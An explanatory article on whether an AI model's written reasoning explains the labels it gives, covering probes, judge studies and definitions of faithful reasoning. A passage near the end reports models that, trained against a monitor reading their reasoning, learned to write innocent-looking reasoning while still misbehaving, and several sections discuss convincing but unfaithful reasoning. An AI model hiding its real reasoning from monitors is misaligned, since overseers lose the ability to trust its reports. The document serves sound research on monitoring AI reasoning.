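# Does a language model's reasoning before a label explain the label? Written justification, internal computation and the validation of probes

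## How a model produces a label, with and without written reasoning

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are often used to sort things as well as to converse. A forum operator can ask a model whether a user's comment is harmful, a teacher can ask it for a grade, and a test designer can ask it for the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The label is the short final output that someone then scores, such as a class, verdict, grade or letter. Many users ask the model to reason in writing before it gives the label, partly because this makes some labels more accurate and partly because the text reads like an explanation of the model's choice. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Whether it explains the label depends on how the model produces the label internally.

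Suppose a prompt asks a model to label the comment "Nobody here wants you. Find another forum." with a single word, harmful or harmless. The model's answer is a direct label, because the model wrote nothing before it. A second prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning first. The model might then write that the comment addresses one person and contains no threat, but that its purpose is nonetheless to drive that person away, before answering "harmful". That final word is a reasoned label. The same network produces both labels, but it does much more computation before the reasoned label because it has to generate the reasoning first.

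### From the prompt to a direct label

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one layer at a time. The numbers at each layer and token are the model's activations. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) used four small models with 16 to 34 layers and 1,024 to 3,072 numbers per token, and larger models have more of both.

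*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two operations inside each layer. The first is attention. For each token, several "attention heads" assign weights to that token and every earlier one, and each head mixes information from those positions in proportion to its weights. This is how the activations at "you" come to reflect the "nobody" before it. The second operation, a feed-forward block, transforms the list at each token separately. Both operations add their results to the existing list, so the list at the top layer includes the contributions of every layer. The model uses the top-layer list at the last token to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The whole computation, from input tokens to probabilities, is called a forward pass.

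With the first prompt, the model does nearly all the computation for the label in its pass over the prompt. That pass might give "harmful" a probability of 0.81 and "harmless" 0.17, with the rest spread over other tokens, and the software running the model picks a token using these probabilities. A label of several tokens takes a few more passes, though the first token usually determines the label. The model evaluates the comment entirely in its activations, and none of that evaluation appears in the text.

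### Writing before the label

With the second prompt, the model also starts with one pass over the prompt, but the most likely next token is now something like "The". The software appends that token to the prompt and runs the model on the longer text to get the next one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) write this as a recursion in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. If TF(x₁, …, xₙ) is the token that the model produces after n tokens, the following one is TF(x₁, …, xₙ, TF(x₁, …, xₙ)), and so on. After 80 tokens of reasoning, the model produces the label on the 81st pass, from the original prompt plus those 80 tokens. Every pass uses the same network on a longer input. The software often picks tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, so two runs on the same comment can contain different reasoning and end in different labels.

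*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put a handful of worked solutions into the prompt, with the intermediate steps written out, and the model imitated the format on new questions. The accuracy of the largest models more than doubled on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the worked solutions with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Adding the phrase raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set. The model wrote its reasoning in response to a first prompt, and a second prompt repeated the question and the reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the answer is".

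People have read such text as an explanation for just as long. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

Users no longer need a special phrase to make a model reason, because developers now train "reasoning models" to write at length before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training mostly rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to that answer. A user who asks a reasoning model for a single word may still get a reasoned label, because the model has written its reasoning in a part of the output that the user never opened.

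### Why writing adds steps

Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Layer 5 at a given token draws on the output of layer 4 at that token and earlier ones, but it has no access to the output of layer 30. If a result first appears near the top layer, only the few layers above it can build on it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the result can return to the first layer only through the text, when the model writes it as a token and the next pass takes that token as input.

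Repeated squaring shows how writing down intermediate results lets a model do a longer computation. The task is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by some fixed number, square that remainder, and so on. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the squarings cannot be done in parallel. Suppose, for simplicity, that one layer can do one squaring. A network of 30 layers can then do at most 30 squarings in one pass. If it writes down the thirtieth result, it can continue from there with another pass through the 30 layers.

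Li and colleagues proved a general form of this for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Without written steps, the number of layers limits how many steps can each depend on the one before. With T written tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, provided its lists of numbers grow slightly with the length of the input. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain of written steps adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input's length.

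These theorems describe what a network could compute with ideal weights, which training may not find. Li and colleagues therefore also trained transformers on several such tasks. On tasks with a long chain of dependent steps, such as repeated squaring, networks that had to answer immediately needed many layers or failed, while even shallow networks succeeded when they wrote out the steps.

Results from large models fit the argument, at least on arithmetic. Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. Dots give the model extra passes but carry no intermediate result back to the first layer. Reasoning placed after the answer did no better, as expected, because it comes too late to affect the answer. There is also some evidence from inside the networks. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues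 (2026), describes "iteration heads", which are attention heads that pick up the intermediate result from an earlier written token. In a counting task, such a head draws on the token for step 4 while the model produces step 5.

A model can do quite a lot of computation in one pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts the longest chain of elementary operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can run between one written token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it gives upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar count and found no openly released chain-of-thought model above 17,000. The figure mostly depends on the number of layers and has grown slowly,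 because developers have added depth by having models write more.

A chain of several thousand operations is probably enough to recognise an insult, though it is short for a hard proof. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, compared small models with and without written reasoning on two-way questions much like the one about the forum comment. For Gemma 2 9B, reasoning raised accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%. On whether a social interaction was acceptable, a judgement more similar to harmfulness, accuracy was 89.8% without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. Most everyday labelling seems to fall under propensity, meaning that the model writes reasoning because a prompt or its training leads it to, and could have given much the same label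 without it.

Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that part of Astra's network runs its layers in a loop, so that some reasoning steps never appear as text. Looping multiplies depth by the number of rounds. OpenAI's chief scientist put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even a doubling equals years of growth in depth under the ordinary design. The serial-depth argument still holds for such a model, but the limit is higher.

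### The label can bypass the reasoning

The argument so far concerns what written reasoning makes possible but does not establish that the model used the reasoning to produce a given label. When the model is about to write "harmful" after its 80 tokens of reasoning, its attention heads can draw on every earlier position, including those in the comment itself. Information from the comment can therefore reach the label through the reasoning or directly, and the architecture does not fix how much takes each route.

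Because attention only reaches backwards, the activations at the comment's tokens cannot depend on anything that comes after them. If both prompts open with the same words and put their differing instructions after the comment, the activations over the comment are the same at every layer. Anything the network computes about the comment at those positions when it labels directly is therefore equally available, by the direct route, when it writes a label after reasoning.

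This hardly matters in a long calculation, because the model has too few layers to compute the answer directly and must use the written steps. With a one-line insult, both routes are available. The reasoning about exclusion and the absence of a threat could have decided the label, or the model could have produced the same label with any other text in between. A reader cannot tell which happened by reading more carefully, and so cannot tell whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the label.

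### Reading the activations with a probe

A more direct approach is to examine the activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations recorded from the model, which is left unchanged. A basic probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and an offset, and compares the total with a threshold. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, writes this total as w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w the weights and b the offset. His probes for harmful requests each took 3,584 to 5,120 activations as input, and he trained them on questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program) and how to kill a person.

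An example with only two activations per comment can be worked out by hand. Suppose two harmful comments give the activations (3, 1) and (1, 1), and two harmless ones give (0, 1) and (0, 3). The harmful pair averages (2, 1) and the harmless pair (0, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the weights, (2, −1), and an offset of −0.5 puts the zero point halfway between the two averages. A comment with activations (x₁, x₂) then scores 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, and the probe labels it harmful if the score is above zero. A new comment at (2, 2) scores 4 − 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so it is labelled harmful. One at (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 − 0.5 = −1.5, so it is labelled harmless. A comment at (3, 4) also scores 1.5, although its activations are quite different from those at (2, 2), because the score depends only on position along one direction.

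Tsatsos, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros fitted their weights by logistic regression instead of subtracting averages, but the score has the same form. Its meaning depends on the classes in the training data. If human annotators assigned the classes, the probe estimates whether a comment is harmful. Cox and colleagues used the model's own final answers as the classes, so their probes estimated what the model would answer. On most of their tasks, the probes did this accurately before the model had written any reasoning.

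To grade a probe, researchers usually report its AUROC. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one positive and one negative case at random and bet that the positive one has the higher score; the AUROC is how often the bet wins. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here are five comments with made-up scores:

| Comment | Annotators' class | Probe score |
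|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 2.1 |
| B | harmful | 0.9 |
| C | harmless | 0.3 |
| D | harmful | −0.4 |
| E | harmless | −1.5 |

Three harmful and two harmless comments make six pairs of one harmful and one harmless comment. The harmful comment scores higher in every pair except C and D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With the threshold at zero, the probe classifies C and D incorrectly and the other three correctly. Adding 10 to every score leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged, but it puts all five comments above zero, so the probe classifies them all as harmful. AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe with a good AUROC can still be useless at the chosen threshold.

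Measured probe scores also vary with the test data. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros trained probes to detect social-media posts about self-harm, and the best probe for each of their four models scored between 0.70 and 0.82 on one collection of posts and between 0.92 and 0.97 on another. They attribute the gap to differences between the collections, such as more figurative language in the harder one. Tsatsos's probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts as unsafe.

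## What asking for reasoning first does to the label

Anyone who trains a probe on a model's own answers, as Cox and colleagues did, has to choose between labels the model gives directly and labels it gives after reasoning, which can differ. The difference matters most where models produce labels in bulk, such as when developers have one model grade another's answers (LLM-as-a-judge) or researchers have models annotate thousands of tweets.

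Some of these prompts ask only for labels. The basic prompt in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) asks for two labels per tweet, one for offensive language and one for hate speech, and the sample output is "OL, NH", meaning offensive but not hateful. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) covers similar tasks, and one of its four prompts lets the model reason briefly first. The software then reads only the final line, so the reasoning is meant to improve the label and nobody has to read it. People read judges' explanations more often, because a developer wants to know why one answer beat another.

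### Three prompt orders

With a label-only prompt, the label comes with no account of how the model got there, right or wrong.

If a model reasons before giving a label, the reasoning may have influenced the label, or the model may have reached the label without using it. The reasoning is therefore a candidate explanation, which a researcher can test by editing it or cutting it short and seeing whether the label changes.

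Reasoning that comes after the label cannot have caused it, although the request for an explanation, which is already in the prompt, might have affected it. The explanation could still be accurate, since the model can draw on the same activations over the comment while writing it. But the label is now part of the input too. Suppose the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.81 and "harmless" 0.17, and the software randomly draws "harmless". The model will probably explain why the comment is harmless, even though the label came from a random draw. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) similarly point out that a judge's explanation, if written afterwards, depends on the chosen judgement and leaves out the probability of the others. They suggest generating several explanations, one for each possible judgement.

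A reasoning model may produce hidden reasoning before its label, even when the label comes first in the visible output. Earlier labels can also influence later ones. In the tweet prompt above, the model gives the offensive-language label first, so the hate-speech label can depend on it.

### Reading a score from token probabilities

When a language model judge rates an answer from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each of the nine digits before the software picks one. Software with access to these probabilities can rescale them to sum to 1 and treat them as a distribution over scores. The mode is the most probable score, which is what a user normally sees. The mean is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its probability.

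Here are made-up distributions for two answers, A and B, with all the probability on 3, 4 and 5:

| Answer and prompt | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct score | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.25 |
| A, reasoned score | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 4 | 4.01 |
| B, direct score | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| B, reasoned score | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 4 | 3.99 |

The first mean is 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.25. Under each prompt, A and B have the same mode. A's mean is half a point higher than B's with direct labels, but the means differ by only 0.02 with reasoning first, and a trivial change of wording could reverse that difference.

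The 0.97 is the probability of the score given the one chain of thought that the model happened to write, so it doesn't measure overall confidence in the score. If x is the prompt, z a chain of thought and y the score, the overall probability of a score is the sum over all possible chains, p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z). Suppose 20 runs on answer A, each with different reasoning, produced three 3s, nine 4s and eight 5s. Together, these scores would be as spread out as the direct score, even if each had a probability near 0.97 in its own run.

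### Accuracy with and without reasoning

Wang and colleagues compared mean with mode, and reasoning with no reasoning, on GPT-4o and three small open models. Each test item had two answers to the same request, one of which people had preferred. The judge scored each answer separately, scored both in one output, or only named the better one. In the reasoning condition, the prompt asked for a short explanation first. The judge earned one point for picking the answer people preferred and half a point for a tie. The items came from two standard collections, with 2,985 from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous.

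The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases, which covered four judges, three formats, two prompts and five test sets (counting RewardBench's four parts separately). When the judge scored each answer separately, ties accounted for most of the gap. With direct scores, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers on 17% of RewardBench items, and Llama 3.1 8B's was the same on 35%. On those tied items, the answer with the higher mean score was the right one 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

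Reasoning removed much of this information. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate scores on RewardBench averaged about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and about 0.3 with it. Across the two scoring formats, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases when scored by the mean. Dropping the reasoning raised Llama's accuracy on separate scores from 72.7% to 79.3% with the mean and from 69.6% to 72.2% with the mode. The smaller gain with the mode suggests that reasoning mostly removed fine distinctions. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, rising from 87.4% to 88.0% with the mean.

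When the judge only had to name the better answer, reasoning mostly helped. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B, a model built for grading, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o on RewardBench was the exception, doing better without reasoning. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two answers at once is more demanding for a small model, so reasoning helps more than the loss of spread hurts. They tried only one reasoning prompt per format and one chain of thought per item, so averaging over several chains might recover some of the loss.

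### Consistency with and without reasoning

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured judges' consistency instead of their agreement with people. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, which make 15 pairs per question. The judge sees every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. One measure is the share of pairs on which it fails to pick the same answer both times. Another is the number of verdicts that would have to change for all of a judge's verdicts on a question to fit a single ranking. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers to each question in the easy version, while a single model wrote all six in the hard version.

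The main prompt asked thirteen judges to explain and then give a verdict, and a second prompt asked for the verdict alone. On easy pairs, ten of the thirteen reversed their verdicts more often without the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did so on 22% of pairs with the explanation and 36% without it. On hard pairs, seven judges reversed their verdicts more often without the explanation and six did so less often. Qwen3-30B's rate rose from 41% to 65%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 47% to 35%.

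Feng and colleagues attribute the split to ability, arguing that weaker judges need the explanation and stronger ones do not. That account fits only some of the results. GPT-4o-mini was the second least consistent judge on hard pairs, yet its inconsistency fell from 50% to 42% when it stopped explaining. The comparison is also unclear for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 because they are reasoning models, which may still do hidden reasoning when told to output only a verdict.

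Much of the apparent conflict between SAGE and the earlier study by Wang and colleagues comes from the format. SAGE's judges picked the better of two answers, a format where reasoning mostly helped in the earlier study too. The two studies do disagree on order effects, since Wang and colleagues found that reasoning made severe cases of order bias more common.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer would never reverse itself. Across the thirteen judges, the less consistent ones did make more errors on questions with known answers (rank correlation 0.89). But this correlation compares different judges, so it does not show that whenever reasoning makes a given judge more consistent, it also makes that judge more accurate.

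Another experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests why reasoning may fail to make verdicts more consistent. They had judges write grading criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, which cut the share of reversals by 16.1%. A judge that reasons afresh about each pair can give the most weight to accuracy in one and to style in the next, though each explanation may look sensible by itself.

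### Verdicts that follow irrelevant information

Explanations can also hide the influence of something that should not matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave 1,000 comparisons between two summaries of a document to five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

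The texts stayed fixed while the tags on them changed. The judge saw no tags, or a tag attributing the first summary to a language model and the second to older software, or the same tags swapped, or official-looking badges with no information in them. The basic prompt asked for a verdict followed by a short explanation. It allowed ties, but no judge ever gave one. These are the number of times out of 1,000 that each judge chose the first summary:

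| Judge | No tags | Tags | Tags swapped | Empty badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The tags changed the verdicts. A simple preference for the language-model tag should have reversed the choices when the tags were swapped, but all five judges still mostly chose the first summary. In a further condition, the judges saw swapped tags, gave a verdict and then learned the correct tags, after which they changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts.

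Tapwal and colleagues also compared explanations in cases where the tags had left the verdict unchanged. They report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the explanations with and without tags, where 0 means identical. The formula compares lists of numbers that represent the two texts, and it gives 0.5 when the lists are at right angles. Distances well above 0.5 mean that the lists point partly in opposite directions. This is hard to believe of two short explanations of the same verdict, so the size of the reported distances is doubtful. A simpler measure, the share of explanations with language that matched the tags, varied by judge, from about 43% for Mistral to at most 10% for Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr.

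One of two other prompts meant to help told the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. With this prompt and no tags, Gemma labelled 840 of the pairs as ties. With tags, it labelled only 215 as ties and chose the first summary 680 times. This is a poor test of reasoning first because the printed template still puts the verdict before the explanation.

The other prompt did enforce the order. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, and finally gave a verdict. All five judges now rated between 816 and 937 of the 1,000 pairs as ties, whatever the tags, which is close to what the two people did. The prompt changed several things at once, including the quotations and the numerical scores, so the order may not account for all of the improvement. The study also reports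 no confidence intervals. A verdict that the tags don't sway is better whether or not the notes correctly report what produced it.

### Subjective categories

Harmfulness, irony and hate speech are matters on which people disagree, and here reasoning can move labels a long way in either direction. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared direct and reasoned labels on news topics, question types, film-review sentiment, irony and sarcasm. To get the reasoned labels, they added "Let's think step by step" to the same prompt. On large models, such reasoning typically gained 1% to 3%. On small ones, the results for irony and sarcasm diverged sharply. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives each class equal weight:

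| Model | Irony, direct | Irony, reasoned | Sarcasm, direct | Sarcasm, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 65.9 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.4 | 60.1 | 28.6 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.0 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 53.0 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more useful for subjective tasks than for objective ones. In the table, irony scores range from 40 to 70 when the models label directly, but only from 60 to 66 when they reason first. Reasoning may therefore have replaced each model's own way of labelling with a more uniform way of discussing irony, which raised the low scores and lowered the one high score.

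Llama's plain accuracy on sarcasm fell from 77.5% to 56.2% when it was asked for reasoning first. Reasoning therefore changed at least 21% of the labels, and probably more, because any corrected labels would offset some of the new errors. For the same reason, GPT-4o-mini's labels may have changed even though its scores stayed nearly constant.

Where annotators disagree, a single correct label may be the wrong target. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of annotators would call a post hateful or find a given emotion in it. If three of five annotators call a post hateful, the true share is 0.6. A model that answers 0.95 matches the majority label but overestimates the share by 0.35.

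Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models, with and without a request to reason, against reasoning models built on the same base models. On the items with the most disagreement, chat models that reasoned came closer to the true share than chat models that did not in 70% of comparisons. The reasoning models beat the chat models in only 18%. They suspect this is because training rewards reasoning models on problems with one right answer. If so, written reasoning does not necessarily narrow a judgement, and can widen it when the prompt asks the model to consider how people might disagree, as their prompt did.

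An annotator who only wants good labels can try prompts with and without reasoning first on a sample that people have already labelled, and keep the better one. This comparison doesn't test whether the reasoning explains the labels, because it scores only the labels. If someone wants to know why a model gave a label directly, asking it to reason first may produce a different label, and the reasoning would then at best explain that one.

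## What it means for reasoning to be faithful to a label

Written reasoning explains a label only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model produced the label. Researchers call reasoning plausible if it convinces a reader that there is a good argument for the label, whether or not it is faithful. Two other properties are easy to confuse with faithfulness. Reasoning is complete if it includes everything that influenced the label, and causally necessary if the model would have given a different label without it.

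### Four cases

Suppose someone could see exactly what produced a model's label for the comment "Nobody here wants you. Find another forum." Here are four invented cases:

| Case | Written reasoning | What produced the label |
|---|---|---|
| True but partial | "It tells someone to leave, so it is harmful." | Mainly the demand to leave, and slightly a note in the prompt that another user had reported the comment |
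| Convincing but false | "It tells someone to leave, so it is harmful." | The word "Nobody", which this model treats as a sign of abuse anywhere |
| Needed but misleading | "It is blunt advice about finding a better forum, so it is harmless." | This reasoning, which the model wrote only because the prompt describes the commenter as a moderator |
| Accurate but unneeded | "It tells someone to leave, so it is harmful." | The demand to leave, which the model had recognised before it wrote anything |

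The model writes the same sentence in three of the cases, so even a careful reader could not tell them apart.

The partial account leaves out the user's report. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, call such an omission incompleteness and distinguish it from unfaithfulness. A short text has to leave out most of a computation that involves thousands of numbers at every layer. They suggest that, in practice, reasoning is detailed enough if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. The sentence about the demand to leave probably meets that standard for this comment. But it would mislead an observer about a milder comment that the model calls harmful only because a user reported it.

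In the moderator case, the label does depend on the text. If someone rewrote the reasoning to condemn the comment, the label would change. *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Turpin, 2023) splits the reason for an answer into the written explanation and the reason the model wrote that explanation. Readers see only the explanation. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints in a prompt can affect an answer partly through reasoning that never mentions them. They count this in the reasoning's favour because the text helped to produce the answer, but readers still don't learn about the hints.

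The accurate but unneeded account has the opposite problem, since it is correct but deleting it would not change the answer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, draws this case as a diagram with one arrow from the "actual reasoning" to the text and another from it to the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that there is no strong reason to expect post-hoc reasoning to be faithful, because a model writes it when the conclusion is already certain and it cannot change the answer. Both views can be right, because reasoning with no guarantee of accuracy may still be accurate.

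### Why convincing readers is not enough

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of that prediction. They argue that if the judge takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome.

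They conclude that researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations. People who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. Comparing explanations with the correct answers does not work either, because explanations should be as accurate for a model's mistakes as for its successes.

An explanation can help people make better decisions and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would never show what the model relied on.

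Models also produce convincing but unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) asked models paired questions separately, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes wrote a coherent argument for "yes" both times. Either argument might persuade a reader who saw it alone, but something other than the sizes must have influenced the answers. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 16.3% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek R1.

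Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which the explanation fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is on a given task or kind of input. For example, a forum operator might find that a model's reasoning is faithful for direct threats but not for sarcasm.

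### A strict causal definition

In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) call reasoning faithful if the prompt affects the label only through the written reasoning. Let Z be the prompt, including the comment, X the written reasoning and Y the label. The only route from prompt to label is then Z → X → Y, a causal chain they credit to Bao and colleagues (2025). The condition is p(y | z, x) = p(y | x), which means that once the reasoning is fixed, the prompt makes no further difference to the label.

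Suppose a model writes that a comment tries to drive someone away, and then gives "harmful" a probability of 0.97. A tester adds a line to the prompt that describes the commenter as a moderator, keeps the reasoning word for word, and runs the model again to get the label. If the probability falls to 0.60, the new line has affected the label without changing the written reasoning, so the model does not meet the definition of faithfulness.

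An ordinary model may not meet this condition. Its diagram has an arrow from the prompt to the reasoning and another from the reasoning to the label. It also has an arrow directly from the prompt to the label, because the model can still attend to the prompt when it produces the label.

Wang, Yao and colleagues trained models on three kinds of altered example to weaken that arrow. Some paired the original question with reasoning that led to a different answer, some added misleading cues to the question but kept the reasoning, and some removed the question altogether. They also blocked the model's attention to the prompt when it reached its answer. The combination raised their overall faithfulness score by an average of 37% relative to the strongest alternative methods.

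Even when attention to the prompt is blocked, the label can depend on information about the prompt that the visible words do not contain. The activations over the reasoning can carry this information because the model computed them while it could still attend to the prompt. Wang, Yao and colleagues count this information as part of the reasoning, although a reader of the text would not see it.

The definition also does not match accuracy very well. The misleading account in the moderator case satisfies it, because the prompt affects the label only through the text. Reasoning that consists of the words "This is harmful" also satisfies it if the label simply follows them. Wang, Yao and colleagues themselves warn that forcing the text alone to determine the answer from the start of training can produce reasoning that just gives the answer away. The accurate but unneeded account does not satisfy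 the definition.

In a post, nostalgebraist argues that an answer's dependence on the written reasoning alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for that reasoning to be an accurate account of how the model reached the answer, and doubts that such dependence is desirable. In the post's thought experiment, a machine takes over a person's voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian. It then lets them finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". A sensible person says "French", but a strict definition that requires the answer to depend only on the preceding text counts this as unfaithful. On easy questions, a model that ignores bad reasoning may be better than one that follows it.

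### The argument that reasoning is only justification

The case against treating written reasoning as an explanation has four premises:

- The label comes from computation inside the network.
- The written reasoning is another output of the same network.
- Training rewards good answers and acceptable text, not accurate self-report.
- Nothing forces the label to pass through the text.

If all four hold, the text is a justification of the label, and any match between its reasons and the real causes is unreliable.

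Every label comes from internal computation, even one that a model works out over several pages. The argument that written reasoning is unfaithful therefore needs the stronger claim that the model had settled on the label before it began to write. The evidence for this varies by task. Cox and colleagues trained probes on activations from before the reasoning. The probes predicted final answers well on most tasks, but much less well on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most.

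The same network writes both the reasoning and the label. Turpin concludes that a chain of thought does not make a model transparent, because the process that produces the explanation is itself a black box. But the shared origin is not evidence that the explanation is wrong. The model can use the same activations over the comment for both outputs, so its explanation can be accurate even if the label did not depend on it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a riskier design, in which a separate component learns to write explanations from human examples. That component can become very convincing without access to what produced the prediction. A single model has access to that information, though nothing guarantees that it uses it.

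Turpin notes that the usual training objectives do not explicitly reward models for accurately reporting the reasons for their behaviour. Human ratings may reward explanations that merely look good, and the human explanations that models learn from are often incomplete or self-serving. According to Korbak and colleagues, the reasoning that an ordinary chat model writes on request is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output.

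Still, a model can acquire a property that nobody rewards directly. Developers do not usually reward reasoning models for good grammar in their reasoning, yet the models mostly write grammatically because they learned from human text. nostalgebraist adds that models benefit from putting real reasoning into words, because language helps them work through hard questions. On this view, unfaithful reasoning becomes likely when training penalises a model for revealing how it reached an answer. Baker and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this when they based part of the models' reward on a monitor that read their reasoning. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while they continued to misbehave.

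How much the label depends on the written reasoning varies with the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error in reasoning that had led Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer, and had the model continue from there. It then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and in 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. This measures how much the text constrains the answer but, as Jia and Mu point out, not whether the text reflects the model's internal computation.

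### When the text has to carry the computation

The strongest reply to the argument is that some tasks are too long for a single pass, so the model has to use its written steps, which makes the text part of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, planning a series of actions with uncertain results can be such a task. According to nostalgebraist, this makes written reasoning unusually easy to study, because people can read the intermediate results.

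An experiment by the nonprofit evaluator METR supports the reply. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats the reasoning as a scratchpad, not as the model's account of itself. METR gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were so complex that, without written reasoning, a model gave the answer in the clue a probability of 1% or less. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps of its reasoning nor acknowledged the clue. The setting was somewhat artificial, because METR kept only clues that the models could reliably solve and prompted the models to use them. METR acknowledges that the prompting may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

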